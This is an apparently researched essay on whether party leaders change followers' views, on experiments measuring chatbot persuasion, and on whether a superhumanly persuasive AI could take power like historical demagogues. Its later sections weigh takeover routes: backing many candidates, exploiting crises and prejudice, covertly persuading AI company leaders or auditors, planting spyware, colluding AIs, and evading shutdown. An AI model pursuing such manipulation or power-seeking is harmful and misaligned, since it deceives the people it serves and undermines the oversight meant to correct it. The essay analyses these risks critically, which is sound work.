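Parties seldom reverse themselves on an important issue, and when they do, researchers usually haven't asked voters the right questions beforehand. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Danish political scientist Rune Slothuus guessed that parties would soon propose welfare cuts, so he and Martin Bisgaard began asking a panel of citizens about possible cuts before the parties proposed any.

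Two of the guesses came true. In 2010 the governing Liberal Party and its ally, the Danish People's Party, backed cutting the maximum period of unemployment benefits from four years to two. In his 2011 New Year's speech, the Liberal prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, a university article about the study, reports support on a scale from 0 to 1. Average support for cutting the benefit period rose from 0.57 to 0.71 among voters of the two parties, and support for ending the retirement scheme rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among Liberal voters. Voters of other parties did not change their views. The researchers interviewed the same people each time, so the rise can't have come from opponents of the cuts leaving the parties. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties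 Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, put the effect at about 15 percentage points on both issues, compared with similar people whose party had not changed position.

Average support for the cuts was above the middle of the scale from the start, so part of the change was probably activation of existing sympathy. But Slothuus and Bisgaard report that people who had opposed the cuts also came to support them, a conversion on policies with real consequences for people's incomes. The change was also quick, with less than two months between the interviews before and after one of the reversals.

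The study can't separate the effect of a party's position from the effect of its reasons, because the parties defended the cuts when they announced them. Lenz described voters as often following politicians blindly, but Slothuus told Aarhus BSS that he thinks parties mostly inform their voters. A Dane who trusted the Liberals' judgment on the economy might reasonably have concluded from their reversal that the public finances were worse than he had thought.

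### Arguments against the leader

If followers were blindly loyal, arguments against their leader's position should not sway them once they know what it is. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in September 2021 with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 issues after seeing their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither.

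Some of Trump's voters, for instance, read that he supported waterboarding terrorism suspects. The opposing message cited a 2014 Senate report in which the CIA had concluded that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose Republicans' average support for a policy is 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Learning that Trump favors it raises this to 4.5, and reading only the opposing message lowers it to 3.7. If people weigh the two separately, those who see both should average about 4.2. If loyalty makes them ignore the argument, they should stay near 4.5.

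People weighed a leader's position and an opposing message separately. In MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand and Tappin report that knowing the leader's position moved opinion toward the leader, and that the opposing message moved it away about as much when people knew that position as when they didn't. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with additional checks and confirmed the result.

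This is good evidence against the idea that argument cannot persuade a leader's followers, but the study's conditions made persuasion easier. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), the MIT release about the study, mentions that the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. People also read the opposing message because they were taking a survey, while many of Broockman and Butler's voters probably never read their letters closely. A leader who controls what his followers hear, as Hitler did after 1933, can keep their support even if his critics' arguments would persuade them.

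### Why Trump's praise for vaccines did not settle the matter

COVID-19 vaccines tested whether Trump could lead his supporters on an issue many of them cared about. He had a personal reason to promote the vaccines, since his administration had helped speed their development, but his message was mixed. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*, a study of willingness to get vaccinated, notes that he took credit for that effort but did not publicize his own vaccination in January 2021. Before the 2020 election, prominent Democrats had publicly worried that he would rush an unsafe vaccine.

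By the time Trump recommended the vaccines in Alabama, many of his supporters already held firm views about measures against the virus and cared about them. People follow him less under those conditions.

*Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments, conducted with health authorities, in which endorsements by partisan figures often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's polarized them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects and rarely divided people. A leader's endorsement also reaches people who dislike him, so it can reduce support for a policy among his opponents while raising it among his followers.

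Researchers still can't reliably predict when followers will reject a leader's position. Tappin and Mckay (2026) say in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of party cues varies greatly between contexts. Tests have given mixed results for the long-standing explanation that people use cues as a shortcut when they lack information or don't want to think hard.

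### Opinions, norms and loyalties

People who say that a leader has changed his followers may mean that he changed their opinions about policies, their sense of what they may openly say, or their loyalties. Almost all the evidence on cue-taking is about policy opinions. In most of the studies, people could change their opinions without sacrificing anything, since they only had to give an interviewer a different answer. The Danish cuts are the main exception, because some of the people who came to support them could expect to lose money.

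Norms about what people may say can change even when private beliefs do not. A Republican who always wanted a higher minimum wage might admit it only after hearing that Trump agrees. In a survey, it would look as if Trump had changed his mind. Broockman and Butler kept their survey separate from the letters partly because people who know researchers are studying them may misreport their views. But they asked about policies and politicians, so their results can't show whether the letters made anyone feel freer to speak. This matters for demagogues because Nazi radio may have encouraged denunciations partly by signaling that hostility to Jews was now acceptable.

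People in these studies mostly kept their political loyalties. The voters Lenz studied kept their candidate and changed their opinions, and the constituents in Broockman and Butler's study thought no worse of legislators who disagreed with them. The Danish parties did not persuade other parties' voters to adopt their new positions. A leader's power to change opinions on policy is therefore weak evidence that he could make people abandon one leader for another. Coughlin tried to turn his followers away from Roosevelt in 1936, but more of them began to doubt Coughlin than began to doubt Roosevelt.

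### Someone had to win the position

Cue-taking depends more on who holds a view than on how well they defend it. In the survey experiments, researchers changed participants' opinions just by telling them what Trump thought. The legislators' brief letters worked about as well as their reasoned ones. A leader with millions of followers can therefore change millions of opinions without being unusually persuasive. An unknown speaker, or an AI with no following of its own, would presumably change far fewer by making the same statement.

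But leaders first have to gain followers, and that may require persuasion. Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016 without any political experience. Current Affairs' *Are Voters Just Lemmings?* (2019) stresses that he did so even though nearly the entire Republican elite opposed him. Voters who were only taking cues from established Republican politicians would have rejected him.

This reply is right that cue-taking can't explain how an outsider gains his first followers, but he may gain them without changing their minds about policy. Lenz found that voters usually choose candidates for other reasons, such as the economy, the party label or even the candidate's appearance. An outsider may also win by saying what many people already think. Once nominated, he inherits his party's loyal voters, including some who did not choose him. Richard Leche, a man of modest talents, similarly inherited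 Huey Long's machine and won easily.

A gifted persuader could still attract followers who then adopt his other views. Experiments on cue-taking study leaders who already have a party or an office, so they can't show how much persuasion it took to gain that position.

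## What experiments show about AI persuasion

A chatbot has no party, office or following, yet it can change people's opinion of a policy in a single conversation. Researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot that argues for a position and others to a chat about something unrelated, then compare their opinions. Random assignment isolates the effect of persuasion far better than any estimate of Hitler's or Coughlin's influence can. But most of these experiments took place in paid surveys, and people are much harder to engage in ordinary life.

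### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

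The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Another group was made up of 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI.

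The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, and no individual human did reliably better. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the human groups. Some would probably have changed their answers anyway, but the gap suggests that the AI was better at converting opponents, at least on single policies.

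In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more, but the result suggests that the AI won more through the amount of text it produced than through eloquence. An orator at a rally or on the radio does not have to type, so the AI may not have the same lead over a speaker like Hitler or Coughlin.

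In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment tested the AI against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The donations were real, but they were small and came from money participants had just been given.

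### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on 707 political issues, using about 77,000 survey responses. The size of the model and the information it had about the listener affected persuasion less than many people had feared.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
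| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

AI persuasion can also require little computing power. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model from 2024.

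The most persuasive models and instructions generally produced the largest number of factual claims, but these claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its false claims do not seem to be what made it persuasive, since telling another model to invent evidence did not make that model more persuasive. The participants apparently responded to the amount of evidence and were poor at judging its quality.

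This may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13. All four models in the paper's first experiment still outperformed a campaign video on immigration, raising support for the policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

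The evidence on tailoring messages is more consistent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. It also found no clear gain from interaction, but in the much larger study of 19 models, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a short written message.

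Identity leadership theory suggests that outsiders should be at a disadvantage, and an AI is an extreme case of an outsider. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested something close to this. Their chatbot introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and was equally persuasive in both cases. However, the topic was college tuition for immigrants, and participants were not choosing a leader.

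### How long the effect lasts and whether people act on it

Most of the change fades within about a month. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot and a video each raised support by about 13 points at first, an increase that fell to about 5 points five weeks later.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. It is impressive that one short chat still had an effect after ten months, but the effect was small. When donors got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had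 a detectable effect on how much the donors gave.

Changing an opinion and getting someone to act also seem to require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people facts about an issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. A combination of several methods produced the largest, 23.7 points.

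Across the different models and methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing the petition. The effects on signing were all fairly similar, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. The chatbot could convert some people, but its effect on action came mostly from activating people who already agreed, as did much of the demagogues' success.

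Elections are a harder test of persuasion than petitions because most voters already have a preference. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, including before the 2024 US presidential election. Chatbots can therefore affect views of candidates as well as policies. But none of the experiments described here measured how people voted, and a preference stated after a chat may not last until election day.

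### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure they had the participants' attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the topic. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

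For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Its instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other participants had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

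The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved this vote by 1 percentage point (95% range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of its users had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of them never encountered the argument.

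Low exposure explains only part of the difference between the covert chatbot's effect and the open conversation's. On a three-question scale, the covert chatbot's average effect was 0.034 standard deviations. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, which is about ten times the covert chatbot's average effect and five times its effect on those it reached. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of two, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

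The remaining difference is partly due to the strength of the message. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation on another subject, while the open one wrote 212 to someone who was there to discuss it. Forgetting probably mattered too. Among people whose conversations had given the covert chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though this comparison was not randomized. Velez and colleagues did not test how long the 21 points lasted.

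A company could give its chatbot bolder instructions, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, users rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The difficulty with open persuasion is finding people who will sit through it. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chat that paid $1 on Meta, Facebook's parent company, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 wrote at least two messages. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how well it persuades each of them. Millions of people chose to listen to Coughlin every week, a situation that neither the covert chatbot nor the paid chat reproduces.

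### Why the historical numbers are not comparable

The AI's 13 or 21 points can't be compared directly with Coughlin's estimated persuasion rate of 28%, because they measure different things. An average shift of 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100 may not change any votes. If 100 people all move from 30 to 43, every one of them still leans against the policy. The average would also rise by 13 points if 13 of them moved from 0 to 100 and the rest stayed put, but then 13 votes would change.

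The 21-point effect is more like a change in votes, because it counts people who changed sides. If 30% of participants would have taken the chatbot's side anyway, dividing 21 by the remaining 70 gives a persuasion rate of 30%, which looks almost the same as Coughlin's. But the participants were asked about a policy that few politicians discuss, minutes after hearing one side of the argument. Coughlin's listeners were choosing a president, with federal jobs and relief at stake, after a campaign in which Roosevelt had also made his case on the radio.

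Those differences make the experimental figure look too large beside the historical one. Others make it look too small, since Coughlin had years of broadcasts and the standing of a priest, while the chatbot had one conversation. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out.

Hitler's speeches are also hard to compare with the AI experiments, because Selb and Munzert estimated the effect of a visit on a whole county, where most voters had not heard him. Their estimates are therefore more like the covert chatbot's average effect, which includes people it never reached, than the effect of an open conversation on the person taking part.

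### What these experiments did not measure

A demagogue needs followers who stay with him, but these experiments measured agreement, donations and signatures. They did not measure whether anyone became devoted to the AI, adopted its views on other subjects or stood by it after a failure. They also did not test whether participants recruited their friends, as members of the early Nazi Party did. Signing a petition alone at a computer is also far less risky than joining a march or a strike, and it does not depend on what other people will do.

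The experiments also show little about the effect of repeated argument on one issue. Many participants in the contest with human experts had several conversations, but within each experiment these were on different issues. The covert chatbot returned to one subject for weeks, but only in passing. Months of open argument from an AI that someone trusts could have a larger effect than either, or people could tire of it.

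Each conversation in the experiments also had only one persuader, and no rival answered it later. In a real campaign, the other side could use an equally persuasive AI, and their effects might largely cancel out. The experiments would be a better guide to what might happen if only one side had such a system or could keep its rivals from being heard.

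## Whether a superhuman persuader would need what demagogues needed

Well before chatbots could beat champion debaters, some writers on AI were using dictators as evidence of what a more persuasive machine could do. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some people have risen from obscurity to rule a country through social skill.
2. Nothing suggests that these people reached the limit of that skill.
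3. So an AI with more social skill than any human could rise at least as far.

In *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the risks of AI far smarter than people, Scott Alexander writes that Hitler used oratory and an understanding of people's "darkest prejudices" to take over a continent. He sees no reason to expect a superintelligence to do less.

Alexander defended this view against the blogger nostalgebraist, who doubted that anyone could create cults better than history's best cult leaders. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who would turn everyone into a devotee. Alexander answered that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that the most extreme case so far is also the limit. An ancient Athenian might have thought that nothing could be colder than the coldest day in Athens, and it took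 experiments and theory to locate absolute zero. He added that Hubbard was not the most extreme case, since Hitler had gone much further and Muhammad further still.

Alexander's claims about Hitler are partly right.

| Alexander's claim | Historical record |
| --- | --- |
| The party had 55 members when Hitler joined | About right. It numbered its members from 501, and Hitler was 555 |
| He went from nothing to dictator in about ten years | He joined in September 1919 and became chancellor more than 13 years later |
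| Everybody he talked to started agreeing with him | Almost 63% of voters chose someone else at his peak in free elections, and Hindenburg turned him down twice |
| Historians estimate that 90% of Germans approved of him, even during a two-front war | No survey exists, and his popularity fell sharply after Stalingrad |
| Discontent is everywhere, but there has been only one Hitler | Few countries combined so deep a slump with a young democracy and a lost war |

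Alexander also mentions people who hated Hitler, went to hear him out of curiosity and ended up pledging their lives to him. Some of these stories are probably true, but people who left unmoved had no such story to tell. Hitler also took over a continent with the German army, after he had gained command of it, rather than with oratory.

These corrections weaken the claim that social skill made Hitler a dictator, but they barely affect the claim that an AI could have more of that skill. An AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then rehearse many possible replies before sending one. A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that there may be less room to improve on humans in persuasion than in mathematics, because evolution favored people who could persuade others. That may be true of face-to-face persuasion, but in text, AI has already outperformed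 the best humans researchers have tested.

Even so, greater skill at persuasion would not give an AI the other things Hitler had, such as a party, storm troopers and a deadlocked parliament. Without them it could fail despite its skill, just as a chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces.

### Waiting for an opening and backing many people

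Skeptics of the argument from dictators reply that charismatic leaders depended heavily on their situation. Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian mystic, greatly influenced Russia's last tsar and his wife, but largely because they believed he could heal their son's hemophilia. Others at court were not swayed, and some of them murdered him. Dictators' personality cults also relied on distribution, such as a poster on every street corner, which a persuader without power can't arrange. If this is right, Mao Zedong's gifts alone would not have been enough to lead a revolution.

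*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that circumstances matter but argues that an AI could work with them. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. It could also help destabilize a society, and much of Lenin's writing explains how. It would not have to lead anyone itself, because it could back several ambitious people and give more help to those who made progress.

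The essay also argues that dictators can't simply have been lucky, because an open and deliberate desire for power is rare in general but common among them. This shows that ambition helps, but ambition is different from persuasiveness, and the essay concedes that most people with that ambition fail.

Backing many people is the best part of this reply, because it turns luck into an advantage for the AI. Suppose each of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of taking power. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But candidates in the same country would compete for the same angry voters, and they would probably all fail if no crisis came. Spreading them over many countries would help, though each additional candidate would make it more likely that someone noticed who was behind them.

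The AI would then have to control the winner. A politician who owed his rise to an AI might stop listening to it once he had an army, much as Hitler escaped Papen's control. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that AI surveillance will help future dictators keep their subordinates in line, and an AI might watch its own candidate the same way. But it could punish him only if other people were willing to carry out its orders.

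### Crisis and grievance

An AI does not age, so it could wait for a crisis longer than any politician, as long as nobody shut it down or replaced it. Causing a crisis would be harder. Coughlin's broadcasts may have contributed to bank failures, but no speaker caused the Depression in Germany.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that AI will cause a crisis anyway, for example through mass unemployment. A persuasive AI would then only have to exploit a crisis that employers had created by replacing their workers. Governments could still help the unemployed, as Roosevelt did, or make the crisis worse by cutting spending, as Brüning did.

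Grievances are easier to find than crises. A speaker at a rally has to choose a grievance that most of the crowd shares, while an AI could ask each person what made them angry. It could also blame a new loss on a group that people were already prejudiced against, as Nazi newspapers did when Danatbank failed.

Creating a prejudice where none existed takes much longer. The best evidence that it can be done comes from Nazi schools. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could also target children if adults proved too hard to influence. A tutoring program might spend enough time with a child to create a prejudice, but it could not stop parents and teachers from contradicting it, which the Nazi state was largely able to do.

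### An organization of real people

Software could take over much of the work of a Nazi branch leader, such as finding likely recruits and keeping in touch with members. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines several talented people becoming attached to a likable AI. Because each of them trusts the AI, they can work together through it, even if they might never have cooperated otherwise.

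An AI could also imitate some of the social pressure of a crowd. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site talked with a persuading AI alongside a second AI that could argue back. When participants saw the second AI give in, they tended to follow it. One system could therefore play both the speaker and the audience members who are won over.

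However, simulated converts can't march through a city or pressure politicians as the storm troopers did. An AI would need committed human followers for that.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people develop while talking with chatbots, as evidence that AI can already get such followers. The essay notes that some of these people have ruined their lives as a result. These cases show that a chatbot can gain a strong hold on a vulnerable person. But the essay accepts that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, and it gives no evidence that an AI could organize them.

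Research on cults also suggests that lasting commitment depends on more than words. According to *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, scholars of religion largely reject the popular belief in brainwashing, and a conversion typically lasts because the organization gives its members something of value. Chatbots can offer company and advice, but without money or human allies they would have more trouble providing the jobs and rank that the Nazi Party could offer.

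### Access to an audience

Chatbots already have the kind of audience that Coughlin spent years building. By 2025, more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT alone, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance.

But few of these people come to hear about politics, which is one reason eight weeks of covert argument had so little effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could have a large effect only by persuading people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

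An AI that acted against its developer's wishes would have even less secure access, because the developer could read its conversations and turn it off. Coughlin similarly depended on radio stations. The AI might try to reach people through accounts on other platforms, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many verify their users, and expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. Human allies could get around the checks by using their own accounts, so access depends partly on having an organization.

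### A worked example of private persuasion

A private conversation has one clear advantage over a radio broadcast or a march, because opponents need not hear it. Suppose that 20% of voters are predisposed to support a demagogue, and that a broadcast wins over 28% of them (Coughlin's estimated persuasion rate) but drives away 5% of everyone else. Private messages that reach only the predisposed voters and win over the same 28% would avoid that loss.

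| | Broadcast | Private messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain among the predisposed 20% | 0.28 × 20 = 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Loss among the other 80% | 0.05 × 80 = 4.0 points | 0 |
| Net gain | 1.6 points | 5.6 points |

The private messages gain three and a half times as much, although they are no more persuasive. The broadcast would have to win 48% of the predisposed voters, instead of 28%, to match them. An AI could therefore win more votes than a demagogue just by choosing its audience better.

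The example also shows how much a persuader's gains depend on predisposition. A perfect persuader that could only activate existing sympathies would gain only 20 points. To gain more, it would have to convert some of the other 80%. AI has changed many opponents' minds on single policies, but nobody has shown that it can change their loyalty to a party or leader.

Several of the assumptions favor the private messages. One is that the AI knows who is predisposed. If it also wrote to a quarter of the other voters by mistake and drove away 5% of them, it would lose 1 point, leaving a net gain of 4.6. Another is that the predisposed voters read the messages. If only a tenth of them did, the AI would gain about 0.6 points, less than from the broadcast. A third is that the messages stay private, although any recipient could publish them.

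The 4-point loss is an assumption too. A broadcast can lose votes only among people who would otherwise have supported the demagogue, and many of the 80% would not have supported him anyway. Coughlin's 28% is also a rate for regular listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, not for people predisposed to agree with Coughlin.

Finally, the calculation leaves out coordination. Unlike a rally, a private message doesn't let people see that others agree with them. That matters little for a secret ballot, but much more for a strike or an uprising, where nobody wants to be the only one taking part.

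### Success and belonging

Hitler's popularity in power depended heavily on visible successes. An AI could earn trust by giving good advice. Jones and colleagues tested whether an AI's record affects how much people rely on it. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Some advisers had been right every time and others wrong every time.

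When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful AI did no worse than the helpful one, persuading them 48% of the time against 38%. Participants tended to trust the AI from the start and lost trust only when they saw that it was wrong. In another experiment, where all participants received feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

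In politics, feedback is usually slow and open to dispute. Voters can argue for years about whether a tariff worked, so an AI might not need a record of success on such questions. But some failures, such as Stalingrad, are too obvious to explain away. The experiments also used puzzles in which participants had little at stake, and people may be less trusting when their own income or safety is involved.

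An AI also can't be "one of us" in the way that identity leadership theory describes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them through either a human or a chatbot. Respondents penalized the campaign both for using AI and for trying to persuade them. Yet a chatbot can be just as persuasive when people are told it is an AI, so they may dislike hearing from a machine and still find its arguments convincing.

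Accepting an AI's argument on one policy is a much smaller step than accepting an AI as a leader. But an AI that doesn't belong to the group could still write speeches for a human leader who does. The followers would then be loyal to that leader, and the AI would again depend on its influence over him.

### Persuading people who already have power

An AI that won over a few powerful people could do without a mass following, at least at first. This route has some historical support, since Hitler and Mussolini both took office through deals with elites. In Germany, though, trusted insiders such as Papen, rather than Hitler, did most of the persuading.

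An AI adviser's position would be more like Papen's than Hitler's. Officials already use AI to summarize documents and prepare for debates, and an assistant that selects what a minister reads can influence her decisions without arguing for anything. If it gives her good advice for a year and then produces misleading evidence that a longtime aide is undermining her, she may check that claim no more carefully than the hundreds of true ones before it.

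Jones and colleagues' results make this more plausible. In their first experiment, advisers that had been right four times in a row then argued for a false answer with 24 of the participants, and persuaded them significantly more often than chance. The group was small, and the questions were the ones participants had felt least sure about. A minister would presumably know more about her own aide than a student does about a physics puzzle. She may also have other advisers, and politicians have long had to allow for experts who exaggerate the importance of their own field.

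*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers the leaders of AI companies the most obvious targets for a persuasive AI. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and are likely to think well of something they helped create. A company under an AI's influence could give the AI access to almost a billion users and hide spyware in the code its models write for other businesses. This is a more serious possibility than an AI orator, because the company would already have the audience and organization that a demagogue has to build.

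Even so, winning over a chief executive would not give the AI control of the company. Directors, employees and governments could intervene, as others did against Rasputin. The AI would have to avoid their notice or persuade many of them as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI could influence the judgment of its auditors. This would involve even fewer people, would require neither a crisis nor a movement, and might let a dangerous system stay in use.

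### Rivals who answer back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as a reply to a friend who thought there was something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice a new way to gain power and adapt to it, so the advantage does not last. The essay answers that this market has often failed in hard times, when revolutions are common and a dictator may keep power for life. The history of the 1930s supports both points, since Roosevelt adapted to Coughlin and Long while Hitler's opponents failed to stop him.

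Listeners don't reliably resist false arguments on their own. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how far people felt the persuader had lied to them. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave advisers little advantage, except with people who were already very confident of their answer.

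People judge better when a second AI argues the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of them. In some sessions, one AI argued for an answer that was right about half the time. In others, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one AI.

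The difference was largest when people with mainstream views began with the right answer. About 60% of them ended up with the wrong answer when a single AI argued against them, compared with about 13% when a second AI defended the right answer. Those with skeptical views also did better after a debate, but that difference could have been due to chance. The two AIs were equally capable, so the experiment can't show how well a weaker AI would do against a superhuman persuader. Participants also had to hear both sides, while a voter can stop listening to one.

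A warning may help as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson about AI offered some protection. Such a lesson would take much less effort than answering every argument.

Rival persuaders will balance one another only if all sides have access to similar systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the groups with the most money may get the best ones. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. If most people relied on one company's assistant to tell them what others were saying, an equally persuasive rival AI might still go unheard. Several AIs could also work together instead of exposing one another.

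Institutions can stop a persuader without winning an argument. Broadcasters took Coughlin off the air by refusing to sell him time, and an AI company or a government could similarly cut off an AI's access to its audience if it noticed the problem in time. It would also have to be willing to act. The conservatives around Hindenburg could have kept Hitler out of office but chose not to.
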